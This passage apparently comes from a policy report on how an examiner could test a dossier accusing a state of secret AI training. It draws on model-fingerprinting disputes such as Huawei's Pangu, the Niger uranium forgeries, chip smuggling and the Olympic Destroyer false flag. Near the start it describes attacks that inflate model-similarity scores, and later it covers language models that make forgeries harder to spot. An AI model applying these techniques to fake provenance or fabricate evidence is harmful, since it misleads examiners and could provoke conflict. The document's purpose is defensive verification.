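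*FIT-Print* (2025) reports similar attacks on three methods. After the attacks, unrelated models looked about as close to the accuser's model as genuine copies did, or closer. Even methods that read the weights directly can be vulnerable. One of them, HuRef, also uses a sample of input text, and *SELF* (2025) reports an attack in which choosing this text carefully raised the similarity between two unrelated models from 28 to 95 percent.

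Some similarity measures produce misleading scores even without an attack. *FNF* (2026) reports that CKA, a widely used measure, gives high similarity scores to clearly unrelated models.

The examiner can prevent most of this by running the test. The examiner should choose the method before seeing any results, draw the inputs at random after hashing both models, and apply the same test to a few dozen unrelated models. If State A has already run its own test, the score deserves little weight until the examiner has repeated the test with fresh inputs. Tests with exact p-values are preferable because their false-alarm rate is known as long as their assumptions hold. The examiner has to check those assumptions, such as that the training order is genuine, without relying on State A.

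### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

A 2025 commercial dispute shows what can happen when an accusation rests on a new, little-tested measure. The dispute was about copying, not a training limit, so it applies here by analogy.

On 4 July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI posted an analysis on the code-sharing site GitHub. The group argued that Pangu Pro MoE, from the Chinese company Huawei, was an upcycled version of Qwen-2.5 14B, from Huawei's competitor Alibaba. The Decoder called the analysis anonymous, but a version titled *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), by Yoon, Chun and colleagues, lists six authors under the group's name, with one shared email address.

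Each layer of a language model has four tables of weights, called attention matrices, which control how it relates the words in a text to each other. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each matrix, which measures how widely they are spread around their average. For each kind of matrix, they plotted these numbers from the first layer to the last. They then measured the correlation between the curves of two models, where 1 is a perfect match.

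Pangu and Qwen had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 for the four kinds of matrix, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Models with a known common origin, including one that Alibaba had openly upcycled, also had very similar curves.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. The lab said it had not made Pangu Pro MoE by further training another company's model, and described it as the first large model that relied entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The company acknowledged using some open-source code, which is common and doesn't imply that it copied any weights. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub.

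Critics on Chinese forums objected that standard deviations are not enough to establish that two models are related, according to zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the technology site TMTPost. The objection is reasonable, because the method reduces billions of weights to a few short curves, and similar designs and training methods can produce closely matching curves in unrelated models. The comparison also covered only twelve models, or 66 pairs. Even if no unrelated pair scored as high as Pangu and Qwen, the true rate of such coincidences could still be around 5 percent, which is too high to support an accusation of fraud.

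Later research supports part of this criticism. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, tested the HonestAGI method among others and found that its scores for unrelated models overlapped with its scores for models of different sizes from the same company. But the method gave high scores to models with a common parent, the relationship HonestAGI alleged. We would therefore expect a high score if Huawei had copied Qwen, but high scores are too common among other pairs to prove copying. Zhang, writing after the dispute, still listed Pangu among "models of unclear origin".

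Both models were public, so anyone could repeat the calculation or try a better one, and it mattered little who HonestAGI was. An examiner should insist on the same access to State A's file, because a similarity score is worth little if no one can check it against the weights.

Knowing for certain which model Pangu was built from would not have revealed how much computation Huawei used. According to the model's documentation, it was trained on 13 trillion tokens, but the weights don't show whether that figure is true. If it is, Huawei exceeded the draft treaty's limit for further training, even if it started from Qwen and used only a fiftieth of Pangu's 72 billion weights for each token. If the figure is false, the training run could have been small.

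### Whose model it is

The weights contain no record of who owns them or where they were trained. Output that names a State B laboratory as the developer is weak evidence, because anybody can train a model to give that answer in a few hours. Fluency in State B's language is also weak evidence, because anybody can obtain text in that language to train on.

The file contains some evidence of when the model was trained. A model can't describe events that happened after its training ended, except by guessing. State A says the run ended on 29 May, so if the model can give correct details of an election in July, either the date is wrong or somebody trained it again later. But a model that can describe nothing after the previous autumn could still come from a spring run, because developers often collect their data months in advance.

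The descent tests can narrow down who had the opportunity to make the file.

| What the tests find | Who could have made the file |
|---|---|
| It comes from a public model | Anyone who downloaded that model |
| It comes from an unreleased model of State A's | State A, or someone who stole from it |
| It comes from an unreleased model of State B's | State B, or someone who stole from it |
| It matches no known model | Anyone able to train a model, including by distillation |

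The second result would be very damaging to State A, which would have to explain why State B's alleged secret model was built from State A's own unreleased one. The third is the strongest evidence against State B that the weights could provide. But an intruder might have taken the parent model and trained it further elsewhere, so the examiner would also need State B's access records and evidence of where the later training happened.

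Finding a working model on State B's server would show that State B's machines held it, but not that they had trained it. An intruder could have planted a copy of a large model from before the ban, which anyone may legally possess, or of a model that State A had trained for the purpose.

If State B had lodged hashes of its checkpoints before the accusation and one of them matched State A's file, State B could hardly deny having had the model. The time of the hash would also show whether State B had the file before 29 May. Without such a match, the claim that the model was trained in State B has to rely on evidence outside the file, such as power readings, scheduler logs and proof that State B had acquired the chips.

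## Purchase and shipping papers for AI chips

State A offers its sixth exhibit to prove that State B acquired the chips, which the weights can't show. Suppose the exhibit includes invoices dated January from a trading company in a third country to a company in State B. They list 1,250 servers with eight H100s each for a total of $312 million, roughly what 10,000 H100s cost in 2025. A packing list gives every chip's serial number, and an air waybill, the airline's receipt for cargo, records the flight.

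Forged purchase and shipping papers are easy to make and can circulate widely before anyone checks them. The best-known example involved uranium, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

### The Niger uranium papers

In the early 2000s somebody forged about a dozen pages of letters and other documents that purported to show that Niger had agreed in July 2000 to sell uranium to Iraq. UN sanctions barred Iraq from buying uranium. *Niger Uranium* (Cirincione, 2004) puts the supposed sale at up to 500 tons of yellowcake, a concentrate made from uranium ore.

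The story reached Washington before the papers did. A CIA chronology of April 2003, reproduced in the Office of the Vice President's *Government Exhibit 2A*, dates the first report from a foreign intelligence service to October 2001. After a second report in February 2002, the CIA noted that its information came only from that service and lacked crucial details. On 9 October 2002, a journalist from the Italian magazine Panorama gave the American embassy in Rome copies of the papers. Her source, an Italian man, wanted 15,000 euros for their publication.

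The papers' earlier history is less clear. Walsh's *No answers to questions on blatant forgeries that helped spur Iraq war* reports a claim by Western intelligence that an underpaid African diplomat sold them to the Italian intelligence service for a few thousand dollars, and that Italy passed the information to Britain, which passed it to the United States. Britain denied having seen the papers before 2003, according to The Independent's *'Niger was an ideal choice. We cannot defend ourselves easily'*.

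The CIA didn't keep the copies that the embassy shared with it, because the embassy was also sending them to the State Department. State Department analysts voiced doubts within a week and offered the CIA a set, but the set was never delivered and the agency didn't press for it. In January 2003 the same analysts warned that the papers were forgeries. A CIA officer discovered only then that the agency had no copy.

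Jacques Baute, who led the IAEA's Iraq team, asked the United States for details on 6 January. He received the papers in early February, about a week after President Bush, citing the British government, told Congress that Iraq had recently tried to buy uranium in Africa.

The papers were full of mistakes. Walsh lists mixed-up letterheads, confused dates and badly forged signatures. Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?* reports that one letter, dated 10 October 2000, carried the signature of a foreign minister who had been out of office since 1989. Another document placed a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", though that date was a Friday.

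On 7 March 2003, ElBaradei told the UN Security Council that the IAEA had concluded, and outside experts agreed, that the papers were "not authentic" and that these specific allegations were unfounded. According to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, inspectors had compared the papers' form, format, contents and signatures with those of genuine letters from Niger's government. They had also questioned Iraq and Niger, which both denied the deal. The CIA accepted the finding in *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), four days after ElBaradei's statement. The United States invaded Iraq less than two weeks after the statement.

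The finding covered only the papers, so ElBaradei promised to follow up any further evidence about Iraq and Niger. Britain said it had separate intelligence, apparently about a visit by Iraqi officials to Niger in 1999, and a British inquiry later called the government's judgement "well-founded". But Cirincione notes that David Kay, who led the American search for weapons after the invasion, said his team had found no conclusive proof that Iraq had tried to buy yellowcake.

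### Baute's method

In an interview for *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series from the American government laboratory PNNL, Baute said the papers were obviously wrong on the first day he could sit down with them for a couple of hours. A former Reuters correspondent who covered the inspections wrote in BusinessLIVE (2023) that Baute also needed a few Google searches. Baute was most troubled that the papers had already passed through many hands in national intelligence systems and nobody had stopped them. He blamed analysts who shape their work to please their superiors, who at the time expected proof that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

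The CIA chronology suggests some more ordinary reasons as well. The State Department's translation didn't convey the errors in format and grammar, so anyone who read only the English missed the best clues. France also appeared to confirm the story, until Baute learned that the French had based their assessment on the same papers. The CIA's own accounts of where the papers came from differed too. Its paper of 11 March states that a foreign government provided them, while the chronology, about three weeks later, traces the copies to the journalist. An examiner of State A's invoices should therefore read them in the original language and ask where each confirming report came from.

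Baute recommended comparing every new item with a "coherent picture" of the country. His team had spent years in Iraq and could quickly tell whether a defector's story was new or repeated something that had been true fifteen years earlier. If an item was new and contradicted the picture, he thought it was always worth investigating. Cirincione shows how such background knowledge can cast doubt on a claim without an examination of the papers. The alleged uranium sale was about a sixth of Niger's annual output, and a French-led consortium controlled the mines and sold the uranium to its members before it was mined.

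The picture can also mislead. American analysts believed that Iraq was secretly rebuilding its programme, and the papers fitted that picture. Baute dealt with this problem by considering at least two explanations for any item. It may be good information, or it may contain a flaw, and the analyst should then work out what that flaw could be. He listed faulty measurements, a lack of expertise and disinformation from a third party as possibilities.

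The examiner can build the picture for State B from declared data centres, known chip imports and the companies that usually handle them. If a company with no record of buying computers spends $312 million on them, the examiner should find out why. The quantity is less helpful than in the Niger case, because 10,000 H100s are a tiny share of the number Nvidia has made. The rival explanations are that State A invented the sale, that the chips were really sold to someone else, and that a smuggler falsified the papers for a real delivery to State B.

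### Serial numbers

The packing list is the best place to start, because it contains 10,000 separate claims that the maker can check by computer. The examiner should ask Nvidia and the server manufacturer when they made each item, whom they sold it to, and whether anyone has since claimed on its warranty or sent it for repair.

Some answers would be very damaging to State A. A serial number that Nvidia never issued is either invented or miscopied, and a few hundred of them would rule out copying errors. A number that belongs to a different chip model is nearly as damaging. If a chip was in a repair centre in another country on 10 April, it can't have been training an AI model in State B that day. A forger could avoid these mistakes by copying numbers from real chips, but then the sales records would lead to the real buyer.

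A match is less informative, because the maker often knows only the first buyer, and someone who had seen a real delivery could copy its numbers. Empty repair records are also ambiguous. Some of 10,000 chips would surely fail in 90 days of heavy use, but a buyer of smuggled chips might not dare to return the failed ones.

The maker might favour one side, so to make this harder, the examiner can mix the 10,000 numbers with several thousand others whose history is known from independent records. The maker then can't tell which answers matter, and false answers about the known chips would show that its records are unreliable. This works only if neither state has shown the maker the packing list.

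At State B's site, inspectors should read the numbers from the electronics as well as from the labels, and compare them with the chip identities in the signed reports.

### The shipment and the payment

A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 1,250 of them would weigh more than 160 tonnes before packing, too much for one cargo aircraft. If State A's waybill records a single flight, or a total of 20 tonnes, it can't cover the whole purchase. The airline should have its own copy of the waybill, and the airports should have records of the aircraft landing and a handling company unloading it. A forger can find a real flight on a public tracking site, but the airline's cargo list for that flight wouldn't list the servers.

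The dates in the papers also need checking. Engineers would have to install, connect and test the servers before the run's alleged start on 1 March, so a delivery in late February would make that start date very hard to believe.

Anyone can roughly check the sale against customs figures. Suppose the third country normally exports $40 million of servers to State B each month. If the exporter declared this sale correctly, the January figure should be about $350 million. State B's import figure may be slightly higher, because countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of imports but not of exports. If neither figure rises, State A's invoices are false, or somebody declared the servers as other goods or sent them through another country.

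Few companies would ship $312 million of equipment uninsured. Insurers often share a risk of that size, so several should have a record of the policy. The payment should appear in the records of the buyer's bank, the seller's bank, and any bank that passed the money between them. A company register shows when each company was founded and who its directors were. An invoice dated before the company that issued it was founded would be as clear a mistake as the signature of a Niger minister who had long since left office.

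The examiner should also interview the people who supposedly signed the papers. In the Niger case, Walsh showed copies to Adamou Chekou, who had been ambassador in Rome when the papers supposedly came from the embassy there. Chekou said he had never seen them, and he and the president's secretary both said Niger's government was seeing them for the first time, months after they had become world news. A denial proves little, since someone who had signed would also have reason to deny it. But a supposed signatory can supply samples of his real signature, say who else would have handled the order, and perhaps prove that he was elsewhere on the day, for example in hospital. Warehouse staff and customs brokers may be better witnesses, because they have less at stake. The examiner should ask what they remember before showing them the papers.

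Most of these records belong to somebody who could have an interest in the outcome.

| Record | Who holds it | Who might distort or withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, warranty and repair records | Chip maker; server manufacturer | The state that hosts the maker; employees involved in smuggling |
| Customs declarations | Exporting, transit and importing countries | State B for its imports; State A if the goods crossed its territory |
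| Waybill and cargo list | Airline; freight company; airports | The state that owns the airline; a freight company working for smugglers |
| Insurance policy | Insurers in one or more countries | A state that owns or regulates the insurer |
| Payment | Banks of the buyer and seller; banks in between | The states that regulate them |
| Company register | The country where the company is based | State B for the buyer; the third country for the seller |

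Dollar payments between foreign banks usually pass through a bank in the United States. If the United States were State A, it could see those records, and the examiner might have to rely on the US government for them. The examiner should therefore try to confirm the sale with at least two records that no single government could have altered, such as an insurer's file in one country and an airline's in another.

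### Dummy servers in a Southeast Asian warehouse

Real chip smugglers also falsify papers, so a false document in State A's dossier doesn't prove that somebody framed State B. Recent American prosecutions involve quantities as large as the alleged purchase. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a technology company owner accused of helping smuggle over $300 million worth of servers with Nvidia components, about the value of State A's invoices.

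A larger case concerns servers from an American manufacturer, widely believed to be Super Micro Computer. In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against three men for conspiring to send servers to China in breach of export controls, using false documents, dummy servers and indirect shipping routes. The servers went from the United States to the manufacturer's facilities in Taiwan, then to a company in Southeast Asia. According to the indictment, quoted by CFO Dive, a logistics company repacked them there in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The Southeast Asian company's purchases totaled about $2.5 billion.

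The manufacturer had a real order from a real company, so someone who checked only the paperwork could have concluded that the servers were in Southeast Asia. To satisfy inspectors, the defendants allegedly filled the warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. Fortune (2026) reports that surveillance cameras allegedly filmed one defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, and another person loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them to the replicas. The labels in the warehouse would then have matched the sales records.

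In October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). His plea doesn't establish the guilt of the other two men. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) notes that the company is not a defendant, but one of the other two men was a member of its board and the other was a sales manager in Taiwan. Prosecutors say the dummies were meant partly to deceive the company's own compliance team. A maker can therefore answer an examiner's questions honestly while relying on records that its own employees helped falsify.

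Companies can also transfer chips with much less effort. A CBS News investigation found that some American companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced AI chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Leasing a chip doesn't change its owner, so sales records may never show who is using it.

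### Telling a smuggler from a forger

Smugglers usually falsify papers to hide the real buyer from customs and the chip maker, whereas someone framing State B needs the papers to implicate it. A smuggler would be unlikely to file an export declaration that names State B as the destination of 10,000 banned chips. A private invoice between the smuggler and the buyer might name the real buyer, however, so the examiner needs to know whom each paper was written for.

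Checking the chips themselves is more reliable than checking the papers. Smuggled chips should be missing from wherever the official records place them. If State A's serial numbers belong to servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia, inspectors should visit that company, open the servers and switch them on. If all 1,250 work and contain the listed chips, State B is very unlikely to have had them in April. If the servers are dummies, somebody diverted the real ones, but State A still has to show that they went to State B and not to another buyer.

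Shell companies, which exist on paper but do little or no business, make it harder to rule out either smuggling or forgery. A smuggler uses them to hide the buyer. A forger could put one in an invented sale because nobody expects a shell company to have staff, a warehouse or proper accounts that might contradict the story. The examiner therefore shouldn't count missing records as evidence of smuggling. Even in a real smuggling operation, somebody made the chips and somebody paid for them, so the examiner can look for evidence of the manufacture and the payment.

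State B might also have smuggled chips without doing the alleged training run. Keeping a large set of chips at an undeclared site would itself breach the draft treaty, so State B would have a reason to withhold its purchase records even if the training log were entirely fabricated. The examiner should report on the purchase separately from the training.

### What language models change

The forgers of the Niger papers made errors that a careful clerk could have caught. Baute found them with a few searches, and a forger can now have a language model run the same searches in minutes, before anyone else sees the papers. The model can check who held an office on a given date, which day of the week 7 July fell on and whether a law was still in force, and it can write fluent official French. Obvious errors still count heavily against a document, but their absence is much weaker evidence that it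 is genuine than it was in 2003.

One person using a model can also write hundreds of mutually consistent supporting emails, packing notes and minutes in an afternoon, so an examiner would be wrong to be impressed by the volume. But each document that names a flight, a payment or a warehouse gives the examiner another fact to check with someone outside the dispute.

Improving the forged papers doesn't change the records they refer to. The airline still has no record of carrying 160 tonnes of servers, the bank has no record of a $312 million payment, and Nvidia's records still show the chips with another customer. To change those records, State A would have to break into each organisation's systems or get its help, and backups and auditors' copies might survive. An examiner with only five days should therefore spend little time on letterheads and send the serial numbers, waybill number and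 payment details to the record holders on the first day.

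## Whether a third state made the evidence

Suppose the airline never carried the servers and no bank handled the $312 million. The examiner can then conclude that the purchase papers are false, but not that State A forged them, because State A may believe they are genuine. The United States passed the Niger uranium papers to the IAEA, but nobody has shown that an American wrote them.

Another government, State C, may have made the dossier to turn State A against State B. The examiner may be able to determine only whether the exhibits are genuine, not who made them or whether State A knew they were fake. State A's knowledge matters most for any penalty. If the treaty punished every false accusation, it would also punish states that had been deceived, and states would hesitate to report real suspicions.

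### How a forgery could reach State A

State C could give the dossier directly to State A, since friendly intelligence services often exchange secrets. They usually promise not to reveal what a partner has given them, so State A might have to conceal where the dossier came from, even though revealing it would clear State A. State C could also have been deceived itself, by a swindler who sold it the papers.

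A subtler method is for State C to leave the files where State A's spies will find them, such as on a server that State A has been secretly reading for years, or even on State B's own machines. State A would probably trust these files more than files it was given, because it had to work for them and their owner seemed to be hiding them.

The examiner should ask State A when and how it received each file, and what it did next. A deceived government will often have tried to check the story, perhaps by ordering new satellite images of the site or asking other intelligence services what they knew. An order in a foreign imagery company's records is harder to fake afterwards than State A's internal memos. It is still only modest evidence of good faith, because a careful forger might order images just to appear deceived.

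### Who could gain

A rival outside the agreement could keep training while State A and State B held back. It would gain most if State A wrecked State B's data centres but the agreement survived, since its collapse would free both states to race again.

A state with a weak AI programme might want to delay both powers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest that such a state, giving Russia as an example, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They don't discuss forgery, but it would be far cheaper and safer than war. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, warn in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that a lead of several months in AI could provoke strikes on AI infrastructure, and that AI-generated disinformation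 could hide who was behind an attack. With a good enough forgery, State C could get State A to carry out the strike.

An AI company could also forge the evidence. It might want inspectors to close a competitor's site, or want the training limit to collapse so that it could build larger models. It would have real training logs to copy from, which many governments lack. A faction inside State A that opposed the agreement could forge evidence to deceive its own leaders. State B might even circulate a clumsy forgery about itself, so that genuine evidence would look suspect when it came out.

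Because there are so many possible motives, the examiner learns more from what the forger knew. If the training log correctly names a storage system that State B never disclosed, its maker had inside information. Mistakes can be just as useful. Suppose the dossier omits the site's second grid connection, which State A had described in a published report two years earlier. State A's intelligence service is then a less likely author, unless it made the mistake on purpose.

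### The Olympic Destroyer attack

A cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics shows, by analogy, how investigators can expose a false clue about who fabricated evidence of prohibited AI training. On 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer paralysed computer systems and shut down display monitors, according to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018). Kaspersky, a Russian security company, examined an infected server at a hotel near the Games and published its reasoning on its research site, Securelist.

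The first clue was that the file-erasing part of the program worked much like an older program by Lazarus, a hacking group that investigators link to North Korea. Both overwrote files with zeros in blocks of 4,096 bytes, but the older one also renamed each file and then deleted it. Kaspersky considered this weak evidence of a connection to Lazarus.

The second clue looked much stronger. Microsoft's standard tools for building Windows programs add a hidden list, called the Rich header, of the tools used and the number of components each produced. The list in Olympic Destroyer's file eraser was identical to the one in the Lazarus program. Security Affairs quotes Kaspersky as finding a 100 percent match with Lazarus files and no overlap with any other known file. On its own, this suggested that the same people had built both programs on the same set-up.

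Kaspersky's researchers then compared the list with the program it was attached to and found that somebody had copied it from the Lazarus program. The list was typical of a small program built with Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft toolkit from the 1990s, which the Lazarus program was. But Olympic Destroyer's eraser referred to a Windows component that didn't exist when Visual Studio 6 came out, and it began with start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. When the researchers built a nearly identical program with the 2010 version, they got a completely different list, with 58 components of one kind where the suspicious list had 11.

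They also found another copy of the eraser, uploaded from France to a virus-scanning service on the day of the attack. According to its internal date, its makers built it at 10:42 GMT, more than an hour and a half after the attack on the hotels. It no longer waited 60 minutes before shutting a computer down, and its list was genuine. Securelist's explanation is that the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to insert the false one. The date could be false, but the case doesn't depend on it.

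Kaspersky could now show that the clue was false, but not who had planted it. In March it called the attack's origin "still an open question", although the attackers had used an internet host and a privacy service that it had previously seen a Russian-speaking group use. SecurityWeek raised the possibility that Russian hackers had tried to frame the North Koreans, and reported that another firm, Intezer, had found links to China. In October 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks, and Britain blamed the same agency.

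Kaspersky noticed the match on 13 February and had published its proof by 9 March. The American charges came more than two and a half years after the attack. An examiner may likewise have to report that a dossier is false long before anyone can show who made it.

A Russian company had an obvious interest in who took the blame, but anyone with a copy of the program could check its proof by comparing the list with the code. The proof also discredited the strongest evidence against North Korea, which left more room to suspect Russia.

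### Clues that fit too well

Kaspersky's researchers were wary from the start because the match seemed "too good to be true". An examiner can likewise begin by asking whether a clue was too easy to find. The forged clues in this case were hard for most people to find, and SBS reports that Kaspersky's researcher Vitaly Kamluk called the attack one of the most sophisticated of its kind for that reason. The attackers had apparently gambled that a specialist would look. The examiner should therefore also ask whether a clue lay where this particular investigator was likely to search. If State A's analysts always inspect a document's author field, State C will plant a clue there.

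Examiners can learn more by checking whether the clue agrees with details that the forger had no reason to fake. The start-up code exposed the forgery in Olympic Destroyer. The attackers had left that code alone because hardly anyone uses it to identify who wrote a program. Suppose State A's training log contains folder names in State B's language and the name of a State B laboratory. Any forger would think of those, so the examiner should look at when engineers changed the settings by hand. If the log is genuine, most changes should fall within State B's working day, with fewer on its public holidays. If they cluster between one and nine in the morning, State B time, the log's author may have been working office hours in a country eight hours ahead. Engineers do work through the night on large runs, so this would only be a lead.

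Clues that point in several directions are also suspicious. Five days after the Olympic attack, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) warned that the program's resemblances to unrelated malware might be meant to confuse researchers.

The examiner should be equally strict with clues that incriminate State A. If the author field of a forged invoice names one of State A's intelligence units, State C might have planted the name so that the forgery would do as much damage if exposed as if believed. A professional forger in that unit would be unlikely to leave its name there.

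### Catalytic war

During the Cold War, strategists feared that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They called this catalytic war, because a chemical catalyst sets off a reaction without being changed by it (Modern War Institute, *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*). By 1962 the idea had its own theoretical literature, including Kobe's *A theory of catalytic war* (1962).

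No third party has ever set off a nuclear war between two other states, and many experts thought the idea unworkable. Johnson (2021) argues in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* that it is becoming more plausible, because a third party can now provoke a crisis with false information and without a bomb. His article for the Modern War Institute describes a real case from 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too, and Israel's defence ministry then declared the report fictitious. The minister believed a crude fake, but the exchange went no further, so the case doesn't show that such a fake can start a war.

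Johnson also describes an imaginary case closer to State A's. In it, a government hires hackers to fake a video of a second country's commanders planning an attack on a third, then leaks the video into the third country's intelligence system. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (March 2026) warned that people can now make realistic fakes so quickly and in such numbers that checking them in time may become impossible.

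In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained what would make this kind of mischief dangerous. He argued that wars result from decisions rather than accidents. A leader with ambiguous evidence of an attack will act on it quickly only if striking an hour sooner brings a great advantage. Each side also expects the other to feel this pressure, which makes both more nervous. Schelling's remedy was weapons that could survive a surprise attack. Their owner could safely wait for better evidence, and an enemy who knew this could safely wait too.

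### Threats to sabotage AI projects

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter each other from building dangerous AI. Under their scheme, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, if a state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or ultimately with strikes on data centres. Every state would expect this, which should deter them all from trying.

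Under the scheme, a state would disable a rival's project once it believed the project was an unacceptable risk, so a forger needs only to create that belief.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose measures against misreading. States would agree on a ladder of escalation, so that nobody mistook a minor act of sabotage for the start of a war. They would build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections would help them tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. Of these, inspections are the best protection against a forged dossier, because State A could check the suspected site for itself. Remote data centres would reduce the harm from a mistaken strike, but they might make a government more willing to risk one.

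Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can observe each other well enough. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he imagines that the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence and sabotages it. He also expects states to spread disinformation that understates their own progress, so as to avoid attack. State C would instead exaggerate another state's progress. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) likewise expect the threats to stay stable only if states can see a great deal of each other's projects, and they rate the risk of war as high. They work at the institute that wrote the draft treaty and favour a negotiated halt instead.

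Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that their measures would reduce that danger. This is a fair answer to someone who prefers an unregulated race. It is less persuasive to someone who prefers an agreement with inspections and an examiner, although Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a way to reach such an agreement.

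Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compares deterrence by sabotage with nuclear deterrence, and he and Oscar Delaney object that a victim may not know who sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that attribution isn't needed, because the prospect of sabotage deters a project whoever the saboteur is. But the saboteur still has to know who is running the dangerous project, and a forged dossier can mislead it about that. If sabotage is anonymous, State C could also damage State B's data centre and let State B blame State A.

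MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that the original proposal doesn't define precisely which projects would justify sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja consider some ambiguity useful. They note that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and that no rival seems to want to find out exactly how destructive it would have to be. But a vague limit helps a forger. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, State C would have to invent a chip count, a running time and a level of electricity use to accuse State B of exceeding it, and an examiner could check all three. Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of a forbidden project is a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI without human help. A data centre doing this might look from outside much like one serving customers, so a false charge would be harder to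 disprove.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that the scheme also can't deter anyone unless it is widely believed. If governments came to believe in it, State C could count on State A to react to the right document.

### Whether haste rewards the forger

A rough formula helps to show how much State C gains when State A acts quickly:

expected gain = s × G − c − i × L

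Here s is the chance that nobody exposes the forgery before State A acts, G is what the action is worth to State C, and c is the cost of making the forgery. i is the chance that somebody eventually identifies State C, and L is what State C would then lose. Suppose, for illustration, that G and L are both 100, c is 5 and i is 10 percent.

| State A acts after | Chance that the forgery survives | State C's expected gain |
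|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 80% | 65 |
| 5 days | 40% | 25 |
| 60 days | 10% | −5 |

In one day, an examiner might search for older satellite pictures and do the arithmetic on chips and power. Sixty days would leave time for answers from banks and grid companies, and perhaps for an inspection. The survival rates are guesses, but more time for checking can only lower the true rates.

Thin evidence also helps State C by giving the examiner less to test. If State A will act on one intercepted memo, State C doesn't need to forge a power log that the examiner could check. This saves State C some expense, but the better chance of escaping detection matters much more.

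Responding quickly does much less harm when the first response is mild. If State A began with a short suspension of chip sales, worth only 10 to State C, even an 80 percent chance of success would give State C an expected gain of 8, leaving it with an expected loss of 7 overall. Escalating in steps could therefore discourage framing if states demanded stronger evidence at each step. The draft treaty does not require stronger evidence for more severe protective actions.

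Waiting is risky if the accusation is true. Arnold notes that failing to detect a rival's breakthrough could be as disastrous as attacking without cause, so a fearful government may prefer to strike. How long it can safely wait depends on how fast AI could improve itself. David Abecassis, one of the draft treaty's authors, has argued that this could take days to weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. State A would usually have several weeks to check the evidence if the longer projections are right, but it might not if Abecassis is.

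Whether Schelling's remedy carries over to AI depends on the same question. State A can wait if it will still be able to stop the project next month. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation, which would help preserve that ability. In Schelling's argument, by contrast, well-protected weapons let states wait. Neither approach helps once a model exists, because 800 gigabytes of weights fit on a portable drive. State A's dossier describes a run that has already ended, so destroying the data centre would achieve little if State B had copied the weights. That gives State A less reason to hurry than it would have during a run.

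### Direct contact between the two powers

Schelling thought that direct contact could help after mischief by a third party. The two powers might not be able to establish what had happened, but each could tell the other that it wasn't preparing to fight over it. Johnson suggests that a state could use a back channel to convince its rival that a report was false. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could be used for this if both agreed that a charge of secret training counted as an incident.

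State B would deny the charge whether or not it was guilty, so it has to offer something that State A can check. Schelling proposed keeping observers ready for a country to invite, and he expected governments in a crisis to accept inspections they would normally refuse, if the other side did the same. State B could admit State A's engineers the same afternoon and let them send fresh challenges to the chips. In return, State A could open one of its own sites and call off any preparations for sabotage. They would need to agree on a timetable, since neither would want to go first.

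The channel also has to be secure. Someone who can forge a training log may be able to forge a minister's voice, so officials should exchange keys or code words long before a crisis. If State A did make the dossier, talking won't persuade it to stop, though it would have to explain why it turned down an immediate inspection.

The two powers can also compare documents. Johnson describes a "double-sided" attack, in which a third party convinces each state that the other is responsible. State C might have sent State B a dossier about a secret run in State A at about the time State A received one about State B. If both dossiers contained the same ten minutes of power readings, or invoices with the same misspelled address, they would very probably share a source, but the governments could discover this only if one showed its copy to the other.

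## When the accused state says genuine evidence is fake

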